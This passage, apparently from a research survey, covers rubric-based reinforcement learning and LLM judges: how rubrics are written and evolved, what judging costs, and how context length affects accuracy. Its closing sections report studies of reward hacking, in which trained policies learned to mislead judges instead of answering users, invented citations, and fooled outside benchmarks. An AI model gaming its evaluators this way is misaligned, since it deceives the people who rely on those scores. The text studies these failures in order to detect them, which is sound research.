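DR Tulu's initial rubric comes from a single search. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, put much more work into this stage. Their system, DR-Rubric, has a model search over several rounds, using what it has found to choose the next query. It looks for what a good answer must contain and for common mistakes. It then turns the evidence into separate yes-or-no constraints, and the reward is the share of them that a response satisfies. One constraint, for example, is that the response should not claim that standard attention takes O(n log n) time. (The correct figure is O(n²).)

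Mei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with rubrics from different sources. They also let the model write its own rubrics, train on them, and repeat the process with the improved model. GPQA and MMLU-Pro, in the last two columns, are tests of expert knowledge and reasoning.

| Source of the rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
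| Before this training | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 | 73.8 |
| Criteria supplied with the training data | 73.2 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 74.8 |
| Gemini | 71.7 | 41.5 | 57.3 | 75.0 |
| The model itself, third round | 72.4 | 39.5 | 55.8 | 78.0 |

The rubrics GPT-5 wrote after doing research worked at least as well on the two research benchmarks as criteria designed to match the tests. But the comparison didn't include rubrics GPT-5 wrote without searching, so it doesn't show whether the research helped or GPT-5 is just a strong writer. It also doesn't settle whether DR-Rubric is better than DR Tulu, because DR Tulu scored lower in this paper's tests, which used a simulated search engine, than in those by Shao and colleagues. It scored 67.1 instead of 75.7 on ResearchQA, and 35.5 instead of 45.4 on DeepResearchBench.

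Rubrics with 40 to 50 constraints gave the best results on research tasks, while those with 5 to 8 did best on expert reasoning.

Letting the model write its own rubrics eventually failed. When Mei and colleagues deliberately continued training a 30-billion-parameter model this way, its average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training broke down in the fifth. One round before the collapse, the share of rewards that were either 0 or at least 0.99 rose from 5% to 20%. They suggest stopping when this share exceeds both 15% and twice its previous value. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns of such feedback loops whenever rubrics and policy change together.

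### Training a model to write better criteria

In DR Tulu, the model that writes the criteria receives no feedback on whether they were useful. EvoRubrics and EvoRubric, which are separate systems, train their criteria-writing model alongside the policy.

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one base model with two small sets of added weights, one for answering and one for writing rubrics. For each question, the model writes several answers and several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer under every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score. A rubric earns a reward for spreading the scores, covering varied criteria, resembling an expert's rubric, and helping the answering model revise its answers. The rubric writer sees only the question, so differences between answers influence it through the reward that updates its weights.

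On the hard cases in HealthBench, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained this way earned 36.6% of the available points, compared with 27.8% for one trained on fixed expert rubrics. A version trained without any expert rubrics reached 34.0%. But on another medical benchmark, RaR-Medicine, that version scored 41.7%, below the original model's 56.0%, so its criteria may have become too narrow. Some of the gains could also reflect the judge model's preferences, because the same judge supplied the training rewards and the test scores. Each experiment ran only once.

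*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to DR Tulu because its writer reads the eight current responses and the existing criteria. The writer proposes four sets of new criteria at a time, and a frozen copy of the original model rejects criteria that look invalid. The writer earns a reward for valid criteria that separate the responses, and for sets whose scores agree with those of the other sets.

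On HealthBench, an 8-billion-parameter EvoRubric policy scored 45.1. The score was 42.3 when GPT-4.1 wrote the evolving criteria instead, following DR Tulu's approach, and 39.5 when an untrained 8-billion-parameter model wrote them. In a comparison on 50 prompts, medical annotators preferred EvoRubric's response on 48% and the GPT-4.1 version's on 38%. EvoRubric's responses were more concise and relevant, but they were less often the more complete of the two.

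Neither system searches for evidence, so training can help it produce more useful criteria for judging a response but not find missing facts. As with rollouts, agreement among four sets of criteria from the same model is weak evidence that the criteria are correct.

### Teaching the judge to reject a bad rubric

A misleading rubric can make a judge less accurate than no rubric at all. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) used Qwen3-8B to write rubrics for pairs of responses and GPT-5 to rate the quality of those rubrics. On 300 difficult pairs, a judge trained from Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a highly rated one and 49.3% with a poorly rated one. One poor rubric, for a program that had to avoid extra data structures, both required and forbade a list of results.

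C2 trains the judge to recognize such rubrics. It starts with pairs of responses for which the preferred one is known, and measures how strongly the judge favors the right response:

m = log p(preferred response) − log p(other response)

A positive margin m means that the judge would choose correctly. The model writes 16 rubrics for each pair, and the system calculates the margin with each rubric and without any. A rubric counts as helpful if the margin with it is positive and higher than the margin without a rubric, and as misleading if the margin with it is negative and lower than the margin without one. The system keeps the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair, and discards the pair unless it has both kinds.

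These examples train the writer to produce helpful rubrics. They also train the judge, which earns rewards for choosing the right response and for correctly labelling the rubric as helpful or misleading. After training, the judge follows any rubric it labels helpful. If it labels the rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without the rubric.

With Qwen3-8B, C2 scored 87.8% on RM-Bench, up from 81.3% for a judge trained to reason on the same preferences. With Tulu3-8B, a weaker model, the gain was only from 64.9% to 65.6%. Kawabata and Sugawara also used both judges to choose training data for new policies, and tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a policy's responses to a reference model's. Choosing the data with C2 instead of the reasoning judge raised the length-corrected win rate from 19.0% to 25.0% for the Tulu3 policy and from 38.2% to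 40.9% for the Qwen3 policy.

C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as the reasoning judge. When extra votes brought the reasoning judge to the same token count, C2 still scored two to three points higher on RewardBench. This shows that a trained rubric procedure can be a better use of compute than voting, but the comparison doesn't test outside information, because C2 gives the judge no new documents.

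Bad rubrics also reduced C2's accuracy much less. When the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen3 judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%. But the Tulu3 version of C2 did slightly worse than the ordinary judge when most rubrics were good, apparently because it rejected some useful ones. Rubrics from a better writer, the larger Qwen3-32B, helped the ordinary Tulu3 judge far more than C2 did, raising its average over four benchmarks from 55.0% to 70.4%, compared with 58.3% for C2. Some of this gain may come from rubrics passing on their writer's verdict, since the writer reads both responses. One printed rubric, for example, checks whether the answer is 72 or "an incorrect minimum" such as 120.

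### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric usually contains much less information than its writer had. The judge gets the conclusion that the library opened in 1913, but not the page that supports it. If a response names an architect the policy invented, the judge has no relevant criterion and nothing to check the name against. DR Tulu's instructions also limit the judge to the criterion it is scoring, so even an obvious error elsewhere may not lower the score. A judge that runs searches for each response could look up the architect.

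The rubric is no help in checking citations either, so DR Tulu's separate citation reward compares claims with the text they cite.

Turning criteria into a single number loses more information. If ten criteria have equal weight, a response that fails one by inventing its central statistic still scores 0.9. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoRS* that adding a criterion may therefore not be enough. In their example, a response with unsupported statistics can keep a high score even after the developer adds a criterion for evidence, whereas a specific penalty would lower the score. Their system can change the criteria and how it scores and combines them. It tests each change on recent responses before using it.

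### When a response is better than its rubric

A criterion that is correct for all the responses its writer had in mind can still be wrong for a later one. Suppose the writer has seen many attempts confuse the grant with the opening, and adds a criterion that the response should mention 1911 only as the year of the grant. If a later attempt correctly reports that construction also began in 1911, a judge that applies the criterion literally will mark that attempt down, and the policy will learn to leave out a true fact.

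DR Tulu's rule for dropping criteria would not catch this mistake, because the criterion separates one attempt from the other seven and so looks informative. If it belonged to the initial rubric, the system would never remove it. C2 could reject the whole rubric, but the judge would then also lose the correct opening date. *HarnessRL* (2026) describes a system that edits individual criteria. At one point in a training run, it deleted a criterion it had labelled spurious and restored two it had removed earlier.

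Training on invalid criteria can make a model worse. When Guan and colleagues removed EvoRubric's validity check, annotators found that 39% of the stored criteria for 20 medical prompts were invalid by the end of training, compared with 5% with the check. On a Chinese medical benchmark, the policy trained without the check scored 47.8, down from 49.3 before training. Even with the check, the share of invalid criteria rose from 1% to 5% over four passes through the data.

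An unexpected response can also improve the rubric. In one example from Guan and colleagues, a user asks how to store insulin. The original rubric gives 28 days at room temperature as a general limit for opened insulin, depending on the formulation. One response adds that insulin degludec keeps for up to 56 days, and the rubric writer turns this into a more precise criterion. The figure is correct, but EvoRubric has no search tool to confirm it. If the figure had been wrong and the validity check had still accepted it, the rubric would have rewarded later responses for repeating it.

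## What each kind of information costs

EvoRubric could search for a figure like the 56 days for insulin degludec to check it, but the developer would pay for the search and for every token of results that the judge reads. Comparison responses and process traces need no search because the policy has already produced them, but the judge still has to read them. Longer reasoning adds tokens that the judge writes, which cost more than the tokens it reads.

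### Reading and writing

A model can process all its input tokens at the same time, in a stage called prefill, because the whole text is available from the start. In the next stage, decoding, it writes its output one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it. Decoding uses the hardware less efficiently because the hardware has to load the model's weights from memory again for every token.

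Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest public models, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from late November 2026, gives $2 and $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and $0.10 and $0.50 for the small GPT-6 Luna. For all three models, an output token costs five times as much as an input token. A judge's reasoning is billed as output. Google, for example, notes that its output price includes thinking tokens. At these prices, reading a 20,000-token trace costs as much as 4,000 tokens of reasoning.

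The computing work grows faster than the price, though. In an ordinary language model, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so an input of L tokens needs about L²/2 comparisons. Doubling the input quadruples the attention work and doubles the rest of the network's work.

The model also keeps some numbers in memory for each token it has read, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every token it writes. This store is called the key-value cache, and its size per token is:

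2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 52 layers, only six of which use attention. It has two key-value heads of dimension 128 and stores each number in two bytes, so its key-value cache takes about 6 kilobytes per token, or 0.6 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. If all 52 layers used attention, the cache for the same text would take 5.3 gigabytes. Each call needs its own cache, so a developer running a judge on a fixed set of chips can make fewer calls at once when the inputs are long.

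### How much the judge reads

Suppose the policy writes N responses to a prompt of P tokens, and the judge reads R tokens for each response. R includes the response itself and any evidence specific to it, such as a trace. The formulas below leave out the judge's instructions, which add a few tokens to every call.

| Format | Calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | N | N × (P + R) |
| All pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | N(N − 1)/2 × (P + 2R) |
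| Ring | N | N × (P + 2R) |
| Listwise | 1 | P + N × R |

In a ring, the developer arranges the N responses in a circle and the judge compares each with the next, so it reads each response twice. It would read each response once in pointwise or listwise judging, and N − 1 times if it compared all pairs.

The table shows how many tokens the judge reads in total, assuming 16 rollouts, a prompt of 1,000 tokens, answers of 2,000 tokens each and traces of 20,000 tokens each. It also assumes that the search for each response returns 15,000 tokens, about six web pages of the average size given in Anthropic's *Pricing*. A research paper in PDF form can run to 125,000 tokens.

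| Format | Answers only | With traces | With searches | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 48,000 | 368,000 | 288,000 | 608,000 |
| All pairs | 600,000 | 5,400,000 | 4,200,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Ring | 80,000 | 720,000 | 560,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Listwise | 33,000 | 353,000 | 273,000 | 593,000 |

Listwise judging always takes the fewest tokens because the judge reads the prompt only once. But when traces are included, the prompt is such a small part of the input that listwise judging uses only 4% fewer tokens than pointwise judging. Its single long input also needs far more attention comparisons: about 62 billion with traces, compared with 4.2 billion in total for the 16 pointwise calls.

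Whether a customer pays for that extra work depends on the provider. Anthropic charges the same rate per token up to its million-token limit. Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro, from $2 to $4, when a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. OpenAI's model page for GPT-6 Astra lists the same surcharge above 272,000 tokens, but the company's late-November price list doesn't show it.

### Reading more or reasoning more

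The next table gives the cost of judging the group of 16 once at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. The first figure in each cell is for 2,000 tokens of judge reasoning per call and the second is for 20,000. Each search adds a one-cent fee, which both Anthropic and OpenAI charge.

| Format | Answers only | With traces | With searches | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | $1.66 / $13.18 | $4.22 / $15.74 | $3.74 / $15.26 | $6.30 / $17.82 |
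| All pairs | $14.40 / $100.80 | $52.80 / $139.20 | $43.36 / $129.76 | $81.76 / $168.16 |
| Ring | $1.92 / $13.44 | $7.04 / $18.56 | $5.92 / $17.44 | $11.04 / $22.56 |
| Listwise | $0.34 / $1.06 | $2.90 / $3.62 | $2.42 / $3.14 | $4.98 / $5.70 |

For a pointwise judge, raising the reasoning from 2,000 to 20,000 tokens per call adds $11.52 to the cost. Showing it all the traces adds $2.56, and giving it a search for every response adds $2.08, so both kinds of evidence together cost less than half as much as the longer reasoning. In the ring, where the judge reads the evidence twice, they add $9.12, which is still less than the longer reasoning.

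In the listwise format, reasoning is cheaper than evidence because the judge reasons once for the whole group. The longer reasoning adds only $0.72, but its 20,000 tokens are spread over 16 responses, an average of 1,250 each. Giving every response 20,000 tokens would take 320,000 in one call, and GPT-6 Astra, for example, can write at most 128,000.

These figures don't measure how useful the information is. If the judge needs a source to tell whether 1913 is the right date, 20,000 tokens of reasoning won't settle the question, and neither will a 20,000-token trace in which the policy never looked up the date. The judge may also need to reason about evidence before it can use it. If it reads a long trace but reasons for only 2,000 tokens, it may miss what matters, so giving a judge more information often means giving it more reasoning tokens too.

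Over a training run, the choice of format can affect cost more than the choice between evidence and reasoning. With traces and 2,000 tokens of reasoning, judging 10,000 groups with Fable 5.2 would cost about $42,000 pointwise, $70,000 in rings and $528,000 for all pairs. GPT-6 Luna costs one-eightieth as much per token, so the same judging would cost about $530, $880 and $6,600. A developer could therefore give Luna a great deal of evidence and still save money, provided it can use the evidence.

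### What caching saves

Prefix caching lets a provider keep the key-value cache from one call and reuse it in later calls that begin with exactly the same text. Anthropic usually charges 1.25 times the input price to store a prefix for five minutes. With Fable 5.2, reading it back costs $0.20 per million tokens, one-fortieth of the ordinary input price.

Only the beginning of the input can be reused, because the stored numbers for each token depend on everything before it. The order of the judge's input therefore affects the cost. Suppose one search settles the question for all 16 responses, as the library's history page would. If the developer puts the 15,000 tokens of results directly after the prompt and before the response, the developer pays full price for them once and the lower cache price 15 times. The input for the whole group then costs about $0.47, including the search fee, compared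 with $0.38 for the answers alone. If the response comes first, the calls differ from that point on, so the judge has to process the results 16 times.

Caching helps less when comparing all pairs. In each pair, the first response and its trace can come from the cache, but the second can't, because the text before it differs from pair to pair. With traces, caching cuts the input cost from $43.20 to about $25. The cost is nearly the same if each response comes first in about half its pairs, which also guards against position bias. However, the calls can't all start at once, because the first call for each prefix has to store it before the others can use it.

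Caching also helps when a judge searches several times while grading one response. If the 15,000 tokens arrive in five batches of 3,000, and the judge decides what to do next after each batch, it first processes 3,000 tokens of prompt and answer, then 6,000, 9,000 and so on up to 18,000. These inputs total 63,000 tokens and cost $0.50 without caching. With caching, they cost less than $0.20, plus five cents in search fees.

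Caching doesn't help with a single listwise call, which has nothing to reuse. Developers who can wait for their verdicts can submit calls in batches, for which Anthropic halves its prices, and can combine this discount with caching. Batching suits an evaluation better than a training run, where the policy can't update until the verdicts arrive.

### A ring of 16 comparisons

Raj and colleagues used the ring when training a model against a judge they built for English and Indian languages. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 completions, and the judge made 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. As in Kwok and colleagues' ring, each completion appeared once in each position to cancel position bias.

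The judge didn't see the policy's reasoning. In the worked example, leaving out the traces reduces the ring's input from 720,000 tokens to 80,000, but the judge then can't tell a well-researched answer from a guess.

The ring also produces much less information than a full round robin, since each response is compared with only two others. Suppose a perfect judge compares 16 responses of different quality, placed in the ring at random. In any group of three neighbors, the middle one is equally likely to be the best, the second best or the worst, so it has a one-in-three chance of winning both its comparisons. On average, about five of the 16 responses win both, and only one of them is the best overall.

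That is too coarse for choosing a single answer to give a user, so Kwok and colleagues follow their ring with more comparisons among the leading responses. It may be enough for training, where errors in individual rewards can partly average out over many prompts. Raj and colleagues' judge gives each response a helpfulness score along with its ranking, which can show that a response lost narrowly. A developer with more money could repeat the ring in a different random order, for a total of 32 calls, about a quarter of the full set.

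Limiting the length of the judge's output is riskier. When Raj and colleagues limited their judge to 4,096 tokens, its score on JudgeBench fell from 88.3 to 83.7 because some responses ended before the judge reached a verdict. The developer still pays for those responses but gets no verdict from them. Raj and colleagues recommend checking how often a judge finishes within the token limit used in training, which seems wise for any judge that reasons.

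### More judge calls in each training step

Evolving rubrics add a different kind of call. Ding and colleagues compared the cost of EvoRubrics with that of two alternatives over 500 training steps, using the same chips and the same outside judge.

| Method | Prompts per step | Judge calls per step | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expert rubrics | 8 | 32 | 33.9 hours |
| OnlineRubrics | 8 | 40 | 42.7 hours |
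| EvoRubrics | 4 | about 80 | 60.5 hours |

With fixed rubrics, the judge scores four answers to each of eight prompts. OnlineRubrics, an earlier method, adds one call per prompt to compare responses and find new criteria. In EvoRubrics, the judge scores four answers under each of four rubrics, which takes 16 calls per prompt instead of four.

Ding and colleagues describe the 78% increase in time as moderate, which they attribute partly to running the calls in parallel. But each EvoRubrics step covers half as many prompts as a fixed-rubric step, so the time per prompt is about 3.6 times as long.

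The number of calls is also uncertain. Sixteen calls for each of four prompts make 64, which is 16 short of the reported 80. Comparing each of the 16 new rubrics with an expert's would account for the difference, but the method also scores revised answers, which should take more calls. The judge's prompt also handles only one criterion at a time, while a rubric has nine to eleven. If the table counts a whole rubric as one call, the judge receives roughly ten times as many requests. Call counts from different papers are comparable only if a call is defined the same way in each.

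### When evidence and reasoning share a limit

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. The window usually has to hold both the input and the judge's reasoning, so adding evidence can leave fewer tokens for reasoning.

Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter judge at the chip company Cerebras. The judge reads two solutions to a mathematics or coding problem, reasons about them, and rates each from 0 to 10. The researchers write that this pairwise format put "a substantial constraint on context length", so they removed the thinking text from every solution and then discarded any input still longer than 6,144 tokens. This left 3,634 pairs of mathematics solutions from 628 questions.

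In the first stage of training, the input and the judge's output were limited to a combined 8,192 tokens, so the longest inputs left only 2,048 for reasoning. When coding problems were added in the second stage, some of the judge's responses ended early and its ratings clustered around 5, the middle of the scale. Garg and colleagues took this as a sign that the token limit was too tight, and doubled it to 16,384. They also removed the hardest problems and changed other training settings, so it isn't clear how much the higher limit helped.

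By those standards, each pair in the worked example would fit without traces, at 5,000 tokens, but adding traces would bring it to 45,000. Discarding long inputs may also have made the training problems easier than those the judge would face later, since hard problems tend to have long solutions.

Some newer judges also have tight input limits. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) tests decision models, which return a choice directly instead of writing out their reasoning. One of its tests uses LongRewardBench, where the judge reads a long context and picks between two responses. Two of the models, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, have 32,000-token windows and scored about 46% overall because they rejected so many inputs as too long. On the inputs they accepted, they scored 73.8% and 70.4%.

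Truncating the input to fit a judge's context window is risky. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that judges of code were less accurate on examples that had to be truncated, especially judges with short context windows. But these examples are also the longest, and might be harder to judge even in full.

### Longer inputs can make a judge less accurate

A judge may also do badly with an input that fits in its context window. On LongRewardBench, the small decision model Kev-4B chose correctly 78.0% of the time with contexts of about 4,000 tokens, statistically indistinguishable from every text-writing judge in the test. At 8,000 tokens, its accuracy was about 20 points lower, while GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% at every length. Reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.6, which was 19.4 points ahead of Kev-4B overall with reasoning and 18.5 points ahead without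 it.

So a cheap judge that matches an expensive one on short inputs may not be good value once the developer adds traces or search results. Even one 22,000-token response with its trace is much longer than the inputs on which Kev-4B began to fail.

Large models also lose accuracy on long texts. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested the decision model Jev, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on questions about long texts. Jev's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 93.5% with 4,000–8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000, and all three models lost accuracy beyond 16,000. In another test, which located the sentence that supported the answer, all three did worst when that sentence was near the middle of the text.

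This is a particular problem for listwise judging, where half the responses may be far from both ends of the input. The developer can shuffle the responses and judge them again, so that the same ones aren't always in the middle. With traces, two listwise calls take 706,000 input tokens, slightly fewer than one ring.

Even longer inputs can be worse. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Nearly all were less accurate with the longer input, and three Llama models lost more than 25 percentage points. The models also became more likely to invent answers about things the documents never mentioned. A judge with the same weakness might report that a trace contains a search the policy never made.

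These experiments mostly measure how well models answer questions, and the effect on judging is less consistent. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted responses by length and measured the accuracy of four strong judges. Accuracy generally fell with length on three of the six datasets. On another, it was highest for fairly short responses and lower for both the shortest and the longest. The paper concludes that accuracy doesn't simply fall as responses get longer.

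Irrelevant text does little harm in some settings. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), it barely changed the scores of most judges that decided whether prompts or responses were safe. *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026) also found only a small loss of accuracy with up to 15,000 words of context, although the longer inputs placed a heavy load on the hardware.

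The type of task probably explains some of these differences. When Raj and colleagues increased the input to an early version of their model from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, its score for finding an exact item in the text fell from 95.9 to 14.0, but its score for learning from examples in the text rose from 59.2 to 81.7. Looking for one command in an agent's log is like the first task, and using past ratings as examples is like the second. Later training greatly improved the model's ability to find items, so a low score at long lengths needn't be permanent. Still, developers can't rely on the advertised window size and should test a judge at the length it will read.

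### Sending only the relevant part

The obvious remedy is to send the judge less text. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 166 answers from RAGTruth. For each claim in an answer, they selected the three closest sentences in the source. Together, these sentences made up 11% of the source.

| What the judge read | Share of real errors found | False accusations per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
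| Nearest 11% | 90.8% | 3.73 |

The judge kept 98% of its recall when it saw only the selected sentences, about a ninth of the text. But it made 11% more false accusations, and the result missed the target Kumar and colleagues had set in advance. When they gave the judge everything except the selected sentences, false accusations nearly tripled, so the selection had found most of what the judge needed.

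The extra false accusations make sense because a sentence can be similar to a claim without supporting it, and a claim may rest on several sentences in different places. For the library question, the sentences most similar to "opened in 1911" might all be about the 1911 grant, while the opening is mentioned in a sentence about the building's dedication. A judge that reads only the selected sentences can't tell whether the support is missing from the source or just from the selection.

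In the worked example, sending 11% of the search results would reduce their cost from $1.92 to $0.21 for a pointwise group, not counting the search fees. The saving is worthwhile for ranking responses, where a few extra false accusations may affect them all equally, but less so if a single accusation is enough to fail a response. RAGTruth's sources are also fairly short. On the long documents in Kumar and colleagues' other tests, even the full source hardly helped the judge. Selecting the relevant part might help more there, but they didn't test it.

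Sending irrelevant documents does little harm as long as the right source is included. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, adding two to ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by only 2 to 5 points. This suggests that a developer who isn't sure which document is relevant should send several, at least while the total stays within the length the judge handles well.

### Cheaper instructions and cheaper checkers

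The form of the evidence also affects how well the judge uses it. Kumar and colleagues numbered the source's sentences and required the judge to cite one for each error it reported. False accusations fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and recall fell by only half a point. The citations add a few tokens to the judge's output but make its verdict easier for a developer to check.

Telling the judge exactly what counts as an error reduced false accusations even more, by an average of 3.59 per error-free answer across the combinations tested. It didn't help the judge find more errors, because the judge needed the source for that. A list of requirements adds at most a few hundred tokens and is the same for every response, so with caching it adds almost nothing to the cost.

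Adding structure to the source can increase false accusations. Kumar and colleagues also converted the source into a graph that linked each claim to its evidence, and gave the judge the graph as text. The judge then found 97.9% of the errors but made 5.5 times as many false accusations as with the ordinary source.

The graph worked better with simple rules than with a language model reading it. Kumar and colleagues built it with a small entailment model, which only checks whether one statement follows from another. On 390 RAGTruth answers, the rules found 92.7% of the errors, while the language model found 91.5% and raised a third more false alarms. For this kind of checking, a developer may not need to pay for a large judge. But the small model flagged 92% of the correct summaries in another set because it couldn't handle paraphrase, so it can't replace a judge where good responses reword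 the source.

A developer can also save by gathering extra information only when the judge needs it. Badshah and colleagues' system searches only if the judge is uncertain without a search. Garg and colleagues have the policy write two solutions and request more only if the judge rates both as wrong. With solutions from Qwen3-32B, this method reached 77% accuracy on the 2025 AIME using three-quarters as many tokens as a majority vote. Both methods depend on the judge detecting when it might be wrong. If it confidently accepts 1911 as the library's opening date, the system won't run a search or request another response.

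## Training a policy against an informed judge

A judge that confidently accepts a wrong date does more damage in training than in a test. The test uses responses collected beforehand, but training shifts the policy toward responses the judge rates highly. The judge soon has to rate responses unlike those in the test, and a growing share are the kinds it overrates.

Suppose a judge accepts any response that cites a local historical society, and 1% of the responses in a test invent such a citation. The judge could accept every invented citation and still score 99%. In training, those responses would all get a reward of 1, while the others averaged 0.6. Each update would make invented citations more common, until nearly every response had one. Researchers call this reward hacking. A judge that looked up the citation would catch the invented ones, but the policy could still find other ways to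 get a high score.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, observed this on GSM8K's word problems. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 policies against judges that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and that replied yes or no without reasoning first. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller policy's answers to held-out problems that were accepted rose from 57% to 91% in 150 steps, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. In one solution that a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Seeing the correct answer or checking the addition would have exposed the mistake.

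Testing the judges before training still had some value. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, judges that were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less after it (a rank correlation of −0.69).

### Training with a gold-standard judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* compares judges by the policies trained against them. It uses a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge, which scores responses to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 scored examples to train smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges learned to give a score immediately, while others learned to reason first, initially by copying the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning.

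The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on the small judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts. If a policy's own judge gives it higher and higher scores while the gold judge gives it lower ones, the policy is exploiting errors that the gold judge doesn't share.

Most policies eventually earned close to the maximum score from their own judges, but the gold judge scored them very differently. In the table, agreement measures how closely each small judge matched the gold judge on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

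| Small judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | low by the end |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | low by the end |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | high |

A judge's agreement on the fixed test poorly predicted the outcome of training against it. The judge with the highest agreement produced policies that the gold judge scored poorly, and two judges with almost identical agreement led to opposite results. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

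The rubrics are this study's closest test of information against reasoning, and reasoning did better. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used it in training and when scoring the policy. The rubrics raised an untrained judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, so they did contain useful information. But the gold judge wrote them without searching or seeing any responses, and they stayed the same throughout training, unlike DR Tulu's. The result therefore shows little about how search results or comparison responses would have affected the outcome.

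All the small judges learned from the gold judge's scores, but only the successful ones also learned from the reasoning behind those scores. In Vapnik's terms, that reasoning is privileged information for the small judge, like the pathologist's report in the biopsy example. Judges trained with reinforcement learning alone, without the gold judge's reasoning, produced reasoning of their own but still led to reward hacking.

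Training the judge to copy longer reasoning did help. The researchers trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on the gold judge's reasoning at low, medium and high effort. These versions wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens per verdict. Training a policy against the low-effort version led to the worst reward hacking, and training against the high-effort version led to the highest gold scores. However, the reasoning judge needed as many chips as the policy's training.

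Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, got the opposite result in creative writing. Their reasoning judges did better on a fixed test at every size, but judges that answered immediately trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the immediate judge's policy peaked at an Elo rating of 961. The reasoning judge's policy peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. Earlier checkpoints of a judge could also train better policies than later, more accurate ones.

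The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, which had also failed in the first study. Their gold-standard judge wrote no reasoning for the reasoning judges to copy. It had also learned to give immediate verdicts in the same way as the small immediate judges, which may have favored those judges. A follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

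### High scores from misleading responses

In the gpt-oss-120b study, the researchers read the most successful policies' responses and found that the policies had learned to score highly by writing text that misled the judge rather than by giving better answers. The responses often didn't do what the user had asked. One policy tried to mislead the judge in all of the more than 100 examples inspected.

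The same responses misled other judges. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6%, ahead of the far more capable Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The gold judge's instructions already warned against manipulative responses, and several changes to those instructions didn't solve the problem.

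A high score from the gold judge can mean either that a policy improved or that it found a weakness the gold judge shares with the training judge. Training judges that copied the gold judge's reasoning may well have copied its weaknesses too. A policy that learned to exploit those weaknesses would then fool both judges, whereas tricks that worked on a non-reasoning judge might work only on that judge. The study doesn't test this explanation, but it would account for the sharp split in the table.

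A careful person with only the prompt and the response could see that the response was bad, so neither too little reasoning nor missing evidence quite explains this failure. More information might still help if it came from a source the policy couldn't write to, such as a reference answer or a tool's output. Reasoning text and comparison responses are riskier because the policy writes them, which gives it more room to influence the judge.

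A developer can at least use judges that played no part in training to check for the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a design that compares the training judge's scores with those of three frontier models from different companies, counting a criterion as met only when all three agree. All the judges use the same rubric, so a gap points to errors by the training judge. The comparison can't reveal a mistake in the rubric or a trick that fools all four judges.

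### Acting on a blind judge's feedback

Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when a model revises its response using a judge's written complaints. The experiment involves no training, so the model's weights don't change.

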